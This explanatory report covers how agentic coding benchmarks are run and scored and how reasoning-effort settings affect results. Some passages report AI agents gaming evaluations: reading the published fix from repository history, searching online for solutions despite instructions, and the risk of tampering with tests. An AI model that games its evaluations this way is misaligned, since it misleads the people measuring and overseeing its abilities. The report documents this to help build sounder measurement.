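# Comparing frontier coding models on agentic benchmarks: reasoning effort, evaluation budgets and statistical uncertainty

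## What does a score on an agentic coding benchmark measure?

An agentic coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that AI systems carry out on their own. For each task, the system receives a written request and access to a code repository or a computer terminal. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends its attempt, and a separate program then automatically checks the result. The headline score is usually the percentage of tasks that pass this check.

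AI companies publish these percentages when they release a model, and some also use them in safety decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework policy, OpenAI used one such benchmark to track how far its models can act autonomously (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on code, it needs a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), which is a program that sends it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. An agent is a model running in this loop with tools such as a shell and a file editor. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one trial per task. The configuration is everything someone must fix in advance to get the same score again: the model and its settings, the harness, the limits, the tasks and the grader.

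### One trial, step by step

Most coding benchmarks follow a pattern that SWE-bench set in 2023. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built it from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task comes from an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) and the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The issue text is the question, and the pull request supplies a known good answer and the tests for checking other answers.

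One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue reports that the login code queries the database even when there is no username to look up. To start a trial, the evaluation software, called the harness, opens an isolated environment known as a container. The container holds Django's code from before the fix, the right version of Python and the libraries the code needs. The harness then sends the model its instructions and the issue text, but not the developer's fix or the tests.

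The model then replies with a command, such as a search for the function that handles logins. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats as the model opens files, changes code and tests its changes. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a newer benchmark with harder tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 takes 76 steps on average and GPT-6 Astra takes 35. Harnesses differ in how much they add to this loop. To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a plain command line. Companies also have their own harnesses with more features, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

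A trial ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations, for example, a model may use 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), plus a larger allowance for text it re-reads from a cache. A model that exceeds these limits has to submit its code as it stands.

The submission is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The developer's own patch for the Django issue added two lines, which make the function return early if the username or password is missing. The grader applies the agent's patch, which may look quite different, and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent has resolved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so a failure there means the agent broke something else. Every test in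 both groups has to pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

Terminal tasks don't require an issue to resolve, and many don't require a patch. According to Epoch AI, a Terminal-Bench task is a folder with a written instruction, a container and a test script. The agent may have to produce a database snapshot, a trained neural network, a formal proof or a CAD file. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has copied the agent's output files to a second container and run the tests there. This makes it much harder for an agent to tamper with the tests, and it lets the team regrade old output after repairing a test. The agent is told its time limit and may use the internet, but is instructed not to look for solutions to the task. DeepSWE, by contrast, gives its agents no internet access, according to Epoch AI.

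### From trials to a percentage

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so benchmark operators usually run every task several times and average the results. The Terminal-Bench leaderboards use five trials per task, which makes 330 trials for the 66 tasks in version 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard with a score of 64.8%, which corresponds to 214 successful trials.

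The average estimates pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved in a single trial. It doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. An agent could score roughly 65% by solving 43 tasks every time and the other 23 never, or by solving each task about two times in three, and the two agents would be very different to work with. Statistics such as the share of tasks solved at least once in k trials (pass@k) or in all k trials (pass^k) distinguish these cases.

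Benchmarks also differ in what they average. DeepSWE runs each configuration four times on each of 113 tasks. It counts trials that run out of time or exceed the amount of text the model can hold as failures, but excludes trials that crash because of the model provider's servers. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before it finishes, and reported only the level at which it did best. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that scores each trial from 0 to 100% instead of pass or fail, so a score of 40% can mean that an agent made partial progress on every task without finishing any.

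### The configuration behind a score

The Opus 5.5 result is a useful example to examine in detail because its publishers documented it better than most. The table combines its leaderboard row with the Terminal-Bench team's release notes.

| Field | Value for the 64.8% score |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5, released September 22, 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | max |
| Harness | Claude Code |
| Task set | Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, all 66 tasks |
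| Evaluation software | Harbor, with the command `harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench@4.0.0` |
| Time limit | 8 hours per trial |
| Processor and memory | Values stored with each task, which the team chose after calibration runs |
| Internet | Open, with an instruction not to look for solutions |
| Trials | 5 per task, 330 in all |
| Grader | The test scripts of version 4.0.0, in a separate container |
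| Statistic | Average share of tasks solved, ±3.1 points for run-to-run variation |
| Tokens and cost | 8.0 billion tokens, about $4,700 |

Even these details are not quite enough to repeat the measurement. The leaderboard row doesn't give the version of Claude Code, which Anthropic updates often, or the cap on the length of a single model reply. The cap can matter, since the Terminal-Bench team saw another model, Sonnet 5, reach it repeatedly. The stated effort setting may also differ from the one used. Epoch AI points out that some harnesses enforce or adjust the effort level themselves, in ways an outside evaluator can't see or correct.

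Changing one field while keeping the rest fixed can change a score substantially. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. The gaps between harnesses are smaller now. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness, each with a margin of about two points.

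A score listed under one model's name can include work done by another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, yet R&D World (2026) lists them at 84.3% and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 comes with a safety filter, and when the filter reacts to something in a task, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over partway through. The evaluation company Vals AI met the same problem with the next version. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page gives 85.02% on the same benchmark with older models standing in after refusals, which describes the product a customer would use. The score falls to 79.03% if every trial with a stand-in counts as a failure, which is closer to what the new model did unaided.

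The version of the task set matters at least as much. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were nearly level, at 34.4% and 33.8%. On version 4.0, in the same two harnesses, Sol has 37.3% and Fable 5 has 44.5%. Between the two versions, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired about twenty and gave every task the 8-hour limit. The published totals do not show which of these changes widened the gap. The team now numbers its releases so that users can tell when scores stop being comparable. A new first number means that the agents have to be run again, and a new second number means that regrading the stored output is enough. Smaller differences in the task set can have little effect on scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical faults, and calculated that this shifts GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

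A score also depends on the grading criteria. Senior SWE-Bench reports two results from the same trials. The basic solve rate is the share of solutions that work, and the "tasteful" rate is the share that work and are also concise, follow the project's conventions and compare well with an expert's solution. Grok 4.7 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 49.5% to 36.8% on the basic rate, but the two tie at 27.4% on the tasteful rate. Which rate is the better basis for comparing them depends on what the code is for.

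These fields sometimes differ between rows of the same leaderboard. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, some models had 50 turns and a cap on spending, others had 250 turns and no cap, and several of the top entries used a different harness from the rest.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, the standard measure of agentic coding was a score on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark was created in response to a complaint that some tasks in the original SWE-bench were close to impossible. One such task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, concerns a setting that the code ignores. To pass, an agent has to produce a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees.

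In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each. They dropped the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, then chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's score in the best open-source harness rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain some of that rise, but OpenAI also saw scores go up among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. According to Epoch AI, an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the 500 tasks in under an hour.

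SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model releases, but progress on it then slowed. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentions, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not ask for.

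The 59.4% error rate covers only those 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because models kept failing them. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. That still matters for the best models, which were already at 81%, because an agent that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score about 84%.

Models could also exceed that ceiling by remembering solutions from training, since SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which ends up in training data. To test what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given the task number and a fragment of the Django issue about usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including the exact condition in the new lines. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from another task, and Gemini 3 Flash recited both the problem and the solution when given only a task number.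 GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given too much away.

The two faults can combine, because a model that remembers a fix can pass tests that demand details missing from the issue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. Passing a task like that is evidence of memory. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of a typical score came from this, so old results on SWE-bench Verified are hard to correct. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

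### The benchmarks in use in late 2026

No single benchmark has taken over. These six turn up most often in the comparisons that follow:

- **SWE-bench Pro** has 731 public tasks out of 1,865. They are bug fixes and new features in larger codebases, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) announcement puts the average solution at 107 lines across four files. OpenAI first recommended it as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.
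- **Terminal-Bench 4.0** has 66 tasks in a live terminal, from debugging to system configuration. Version 4.1 has since followed.
- **DeepSWE** has 113 long tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. The data company Datacurve had them written from scratch, so no public fix exists for a model to remember.
- **FrontierCode** has 150 tasks, with the hardest 100 and the hardest 50 as separate sets. The people who maintain the projects wrote the grading criteria, and the question is whether they would accept the code.
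- **FrontierSWE v2** has 34 very large tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, with up to 20 hours for each.
- **Senior SWE-Bench** has 100 tasks, half of them public. The requests are short and informal, like a message from a colleague, and many of the bugs take some investigation to find.

Apart from SWE-bench Pro, all of these have between 34 and 150 tasks, compared with 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Good tasks take a long time to write. Lu and colleagues report that each task in FrontierCode took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time. Tasks are also expensive to run. The Opus 5.5 result on Terminal-Bench cost about $71 per task, and at that price a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost over $35,000 for one model at one effort level. With fewer tasks, each one has a larger effect on the score. Consistently solving one more task raises a score by 0.2 points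 on SWE-bench Verified, 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and as much as 2.9 points on FrontierSWE.

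## What does a reasoning-effort setting change?

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at max effort, the highest of the five levels Anthropic offers for it. The harness sends the level as a word with its requests. Changing the level changes an instruction in the model's input but not the model's weights. The model learned in training to respond to that instruction by doing more or less work before it finishes.

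Much of this work is thinking, the text in which a model plans, tries an approach and corrects itself before it answers or runs a command. Companies usually hide the full text from users but charge for it. OpenAI bills it as output and says a model can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of it, depending on the problem.

### The older method: a thinking budget

Before effort levels became common, developers often set the amount of thinking as a number of tokens. Google Cloud's *Thinking* guide describes one such setting, `thinking_budget`, for the Gemini 2.5 models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it accepts values from 128 to 32,768. The number is a soft upper limit, so actual use varies. In one of the guide's examples, a model with a budget of 1,024 tokens spends about 900 on a short quadratic equation. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to running agents on models from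 several companies, lists a similar setting for older Claude models, with a range of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

Some open-weight models allow a stricter setting, a hard limit on thinking. Sebastian Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the software around Qwen3 can stop the thinking at a chosen token count and insert an instruction to answer using the reasoning so far. Qwen3's developers found that the model could do this without being trained to. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra for it by cutting examples of thinking at random points and keeping the original answers, so that the model practiced answering from incomplete reasoning.

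A budget covers only the thinking, and someone has to set it before knowing how hard the task will be. This suits agents poorly, because an agent may need a lot of thinking to find a bug and almost none to list the files in a folder. The large companies have since moved from budgets to levels. Google introduced `thinking_level` with Gemini 3 in November 2025 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a fixed budget and decides at each step whether to think at all. Gemini 4 models reject requests that contain a numeric budget, according to Google Cloud.

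### How a model learns what "low" means

The training builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions and coding tasks. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. With this reward alone, a long correct solution earns the same reward as a short one.

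To teach effort levels, developers put the level in the prompt and charge the model for each token it writes, at a price that depends on the level. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, is a fairly clear published case. It takes effort as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word. The lab has not released its exact formula, but Raschka suggests that it works roughly like this:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

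Here *e* is the requested effort and λ(*e*) is the penalty per token, which is high at low effort and low at high effort. As an invented example, suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens, or 80% of the time with 10,000. At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the average reward is 0.58 for the short approach and 0.70 for the long one, so the model learns to use the long one. At a penalty of 0.00005, the averages are 0.50 and 0.30, so it learns to use the short one. On an easy problem that both approaches always solve, the short one gets the higher reward at either penalty. This is consistent with how current models use few tokens on simple tasks even when the effort level is high.

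Other developers reach a similar result by different methods. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, gave each training problem a token budget. On simple checkable tasks, an answer that ran over the budget scored −1, lower than a wrong answer. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. Kimi K3 therefore learned low-effort coding from a different specialist than the one that taught it to answer general questions at low effort.

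DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for the modes of its V4 model, using a longer context window and a smaller length penalty for the strongest mode. In that mode, the prompt begins with an instruction that includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that adding the same instruction to another model's prompt would not have the same effect, because it only selects a behavior that the model learned in training.

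A model can also learn an effort level from another model's answers. Nvidia introduced Nemotron's medium-effort mode by fine-tuning the model on answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had written at its own medium setting. Nvidia then adjusted the mode further with reinforcement learning, so it probably differs from gpt-oss-120b's medium setting.

OpenAI has not published how it trained effort into its models. Its gpt-oss models read the effort level from a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 series works similarly. Claude may too. Anthropic's *Effort* guide says that the main effort setting affects the prompt the model receives, and warns that changing it partway through a conversation can therefore make stored copies of the earlier text unusable.

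### What effort changes in a Claude agent

Anthropic offers up to five effort levels, depending on the model. It recommends low for simple tasks and for subagents, which handle part of a larger job. It describes medium as a balance of cost and quality, and says high uses as many tokens as the task needs for excellent results. The xhigh level is for agentic work that lasts more than half an hour and may use millions of tokens. At max, the model works without regard to how many tokens it uses, often for only a small gain over xhigh.

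The setting applies to everything the model writes, including explanations and tool calls. For a coding agent, the tool calls may matter as much as the thinking. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations into one and start work without describing a plan. At high effort, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, and write more code comments and a longer summary of its changes.

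In the Django task, a low-effort agent might open the login function, add two lines and submit. A high-effort agent might also look for other code that calls the function and run the existing tests. The two agents would then have different information about the repository, as well as having done different amounts of reasoning. Similarly, Anthropic says its small Claude Haiku 5.5 model is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when low effort is combined with long agent instructions. Skipping a check can change the result of a trial on a benchmark where one failed test means a score of zero.

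Effort affects some kinds of output more than others. Anthropic says it has little reliable effect on the length of the visible reply on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, and recommends that users who want shorter answers ask for them in the prompt.

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." Claude still thinks about hard problems at low effort, but less than at higher levels. At any level, it can skip thinking when a step only involves reading a command's output. Token counts at the same effort level therefore vary widely between tasks, and readers can't infer how many tokens a trial used from its effort level alone.

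The effort level can also change during a single trial. Anthropic's newer models let a harness change it from one message to the next, for instance from high effort for design to low effort for routine edits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide describes the same option. A leaderboard entry marked "high" is informative only if the harness kept that level throughout.

### The output cap is a separate control

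Each request can also set a strict limit on the length of the reply, which Anthropic calls `max_tokens`. It counts thinking and visible output together, and the reply stops when the total reaches the limit, even if it is unfinished.

The output limit doesn't make the model use tokens more economically. Google's *Gemini thinking* guide explains that Gemini's limit cuts off the output without changing how the model divides up its thinking. A model at high effort may therefore reach the limit before it writes any code. OpenAI's models can also do this, returning a reply marked "incomplete" that has no visible text but still costs money. Google recommends lowering the thinking level rather than the limit to save money without truncating replies.

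Anyone who raises the effort level should therefore also check the token cap. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at xhigh or max effort, and using 128,000, the most the model allows, for agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has a maximum of 128,000. OpenAI advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens for a first experiment with its reasoning models. If an evaluator moves from medium to max effort but keeps a small cap from an earlier test, the score may drop because replies are truncated, not because more thinking is unhelpful.

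### The levels at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's `reasoning.effort` field can take seven values: `none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`, though a model need not support all of them. OpenAI suggests `none` for tasks such as voice and classification, where speed matters most, and lists agentic coding under both `medium` and `high`. It advises using `xhigh` only if tests show a benefit that justifies the cost. GPT-6 Astra accepts the five levels from `low` to `max`, the same names Anthropic uses for Opus 5.5.

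Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon stop at high and Gemini 4 Neon stops at xhigh, so none of the three has a max setting. A comparison of "every model at its highest setting" can therefore run Claude and GPT-6 Astra at max but Gemini 4 Argon at high.

The table shows the effort levels of some models from the three companies and the default level, which applies when a request doesn't mention effort.

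| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |
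| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

### Leaving the field out changes the test

Changing only the model's name in a test script can also change the reasoning effort, because default levels differ between models. A script that omits the effort field runs Opus 5 at high and Opus 5.5 at medium, one level lower. Google made a similar change between Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which defaults to high, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which defaults to medium.

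GPT-5.1 defaults to a reasoning effort of none, which turns reasoning off, while earlier OpenAI reasoning models default to medium, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page. An evaluator who didn't notice this and ran both at their defaults would have compared GPT-5.1 without reasoning to an earlier model with it.

One model can have several default effort levels. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, requests sent directly to the model defaulted to high, while the Claude Code harness defaulted to xhigh and switched existing users to that level unless they had chosen one themselves. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon default to medium, but the versions Google offers to approved cybersecurity customers default to high.

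Setting the level explicitly solves this problem only if the setting reaches the model. Many evaluators send requests through an intermediary that works with several companies' models. One such service, Vercel's AI Gateway, translates its shared effort setting for Gemini 3 models by keeping low as low and changing every other level to high. An effort sweep, which runs the same model on the same tasks at every level, would then report separate results for medium and high even though both came from runs at high effort. Docker's agent software accepts an effort setting for Grok and Mistral models but never sends it, so any differences between levels in a sweep would be run-to-run variation.

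### Why the same label can mean different amounts of work

Models set to "high" can do different amounts of work, even when an evaluator confirms that each one received the setting. The amount depends on the per-token penalties, budgets or examples that each developer used in training. No common standard defines how much work a label stands for, and a developer can change what its labels mean with every release.

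Anthropic says that it recalibrates effort levels between models. The levels of Sonnet 5.5 are "calibrated differently" from those of Sonnet 5 and don't produce the same amount of thinking. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium, where it does only what the user asked for. Anthropic describes these changes without giving token counts per task, so outsiders can't convert a level on one model into a level on the next.

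In one example of such a shift, Moonshot changed its training to alternate between phases with a token budget and phases without one, and tested the method on its K2 Thinking model. According to Raschka, the model then generated about 25% to 30% fewer tokens, with little change in its benchmark scores. This reduction applied to the ordinary thinking mode, so users had no new effort level to select.

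Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Opus 4.7 has a new one, so the same file can have a different token count than it had with Opus 4.6. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 also tends to think more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels, especially late in long sessions, which affects token use too. It also calls tools less often and hands less work to subagents by default. Runs of the two models at "high" therefore differ in their mix of thinking and action as well as in length.

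Software that converts effort labels into thinking budgets can make the levels look more exact than they are. For older Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, Docker's software converts low to 2,048 tokens, medium to 8,192, high to 16,384, and both xhigh and max to 32,768. Docker chose these numbers for its own tool, and they don't apply to newer models, which adjust the length of their own thinking.

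OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6 to keep their current effort level where possible and compare results, while Anthropic recommends running a new effort sweep when changing models. OpenAI's approach is cheaper and works as a starting point, but it can't show whether the two models did similar amounts of work. Token counts are a better guide, and OpenAI and Google both return the number of thinking tokens with each reply. Cost per task is also useful because it reflects both token use and price.

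### Other ways to spend more computing power

Effort controls how much work a model does within an attempt. Evaluators can also increase the total work by running several attempts at once and choosing among the results. In majority voting, the software sends the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. This works at any effort level and with models that don't reason. A score from ten attempts at medium effort measures something different from a score from one attempt at max effort, even if the two cost the same.

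OpenAI sells an option called pro mode, in which GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models do more work before giving a final answer. OpenAI describes it as independent of effort, so a model can run at medium effort in either standard or pro mode. Pro mode uses more tokens and costs more, but the label "medium" doesn't show which mode was used.

An agent can also add work by dividing a job among several subagents that run in parallel, each with its own thinking and tool calls. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to do this, but says that how much it delegates depends heavily on its instructions. A harness can give subagents their own effort level, so the main agent's level may describe only part of the work.

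Choosing a larger model raises the cost of each token instead of the number of tokens. Raschka notes that a smaller GPT-5.6 model at higher effort can sometimes match a larger one at lower effort.

Serving speed and reasoning effort are separate settings, although faster serving and lower effort both shorten the wait. OpenAI's Fast and Ultrafast modes for GPT-6 Astra deliver output more quickly and can run at any effort level. On a benchmark with a wall-clock limit, an agent in a fast mode can fit in more steps, so the reported configuration should include both serving speed and effort level.

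## Does more reasoning effort raise coding scores?

In effort sweeps, coding scores usually rise when effort goes from low to high. Going beyond high sometimes raises them further, but it can also make no difference or lower them.

### Eight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every model used the Terminus-2 harness and had one trial per task at each effort level. The team skipped max effort for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it cost too much. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, starting with the models that gained most from the last increase in effort.

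| Model | Low | Medium | High | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 (xhigh) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 (max) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 (xhigh) |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 (max) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 (xhigh) |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | 71.9 | 71.9 (max) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 (xhigh) |
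| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 (max) |

All seven models with a low effort setting scored higher at high effort, by 3 to 14 points. If effort made no difference, the chance of all seven rising would be about 1 in 128. Raising effort above high had less consistent results. Scores kept rising for Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Sonnet 5, stayed nearly flat for Inkling, Terra and GLM-5.2, and fell for Sol and Kimi K3. This grouping is rough because, with one trial per task, the 95% interval around each score extends roughly 6 to 11 points in either direction.

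Turning reasoning off can raise a model's score or the number of steps it takes, compared with low effort. Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of the tasks with thinking off, as many as at xhigh and 18 points more than at low. Sun and colleagues turned thinking off directly, but they changed the other settings through the effort level, which also affects tool calls. With thinking off, Sonnet 5 may therefore have acted as thoroughly as at a higher effort level while thinking less. GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have compensated for the missing reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks it solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

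### When extra effort finds the published answer

Scores can also rise with reasoning effort because agents look up the solution more often. Sun and colleagues ran the same eight models on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, four from each of its 11 public repositories. The original containers include the repository's history, which can contain the developer's fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%.

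The team then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the tasks again. Sol scored 59.1% at both low and xhigh effort. With more effort, Sonnet 5's score had risen from 54.5% to 79.5% in the original containers, but it fell from 56.8% to 50.0% in the corrected ones. At their highest effort level, all eight models scored lower in the corrected containers than in the original ones. At xhigh, Sol still tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of the tasks, but the network restrictions stopped it.

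Some gains remained after the correction. Between low and max effort, Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% to 70.5% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 54.5% to 72.7%. Each task is worth 2.3 points, so these gains amount to seven and eight tasks. An effort curve on public repositories is hard to interpret unless the evaluator has blocked access to the solutions, because it may partly measure how persistently the agent searches for them.

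### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode's grading is stricter than a test suite's, and some of its effort curves have a different shape. Cognition, an AI coding company, drew FrontierCode's 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The full set is called Extended, the hardest 100 tasks are called Main, and the hardest 50 are called Diamond.

The maintainers' criteria for each task form a weighted rubric. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would reject a patch that fails any of them. Such a patch scores zero. A patch that clears every blocker earns the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that it meets, including those for qualities such as readability and style. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, which is the share of patches that clear every blocker.

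Besides running hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code. These have to fail, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. Scope checks limit which files and how many lines the agent may change. A language model reviews qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

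In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the error stream.

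### FrontierCode's effort curves

With five trials per task, a Diamond score at one effort level is an average over 250 trials and a Main score over 500.

Claude Fable 5's score on Diamond rises steeply with reasoning effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 at medium effort beats every other model at any effort level. At xhigh, it scores 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

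GPT-5.5's score on Diamond barely changes with reasoning effort. Its best score is 6.3%, 0.6 points above its score at xhigh, and that difference equals about one and a half perfect trials out of 250. Scores this close to zero are weak evidence of whether effort helps GPT-5.5 in general, because most of these tasks may be beyond the model at any setting.

Claude Opus 5 scores highest on FrontierCode 1.1 at medium effort, with 53.4% on the Main set and 63.6% on the Extended set, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Its score declines above high effort, so a user who chose max would pay more for a worse result on this benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this revised version gives zero to trials flagged for unfair use of the internet. Its scores are not comparable with those from the first version. For example, Opus 4.8 has 34.3% on the first version's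 Main set and 46.5% on the second's.

Newer models show both patterns. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists the best level for each model, mostly from a data file that Cognition published in October 2026. Some of its entries are:

| Model | Best level | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | xhigh | 52.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | medium | 50.9 |
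| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 50.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | max | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 41.2 |

Of the 15 models listed with a recognizable effort level, six do best at max and six at medium. The best level can change between releases; it was max for GPT-6 Sol and medium for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do best at their default level.

The list gives only the peak of each curve, so it doesn't show how much lower a model scores at other effort levels. If a curve is nearly flat, chance can determine which level scores highest. Six peaks at medium are therefore weaker evidence than six complete curves that fall after medium would be.

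### The same model on other benchmarks

Opus 5 peaked at xhigh effort, not medium, on Frontier-Bench v0.1, a set of 74 terminal tasks from the team behind Terminal-Bench. Anthropic ran five trials per task, and the model scored 25% at low, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max.

Anthropic describes the 1.4-point drop from xhigh to max as within noise. Each level had 370 trials, so the drop amounts to about five trials. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports a similarly small drop at max on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. Two drops are slightly stronger evidence than one that max lowers scores, but chance variation between two equally good settings would explain them just as well.

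High reasoning effort raises scores on CursorBench, which the code editor company Cursor builds from real sessions with its product. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard lists most models once per effort level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 at max effort scores within 0.5% of Fable 5's best result, at half the cost per task. Fable 5's published score of 72.9% is also from max effort. The best effort level therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

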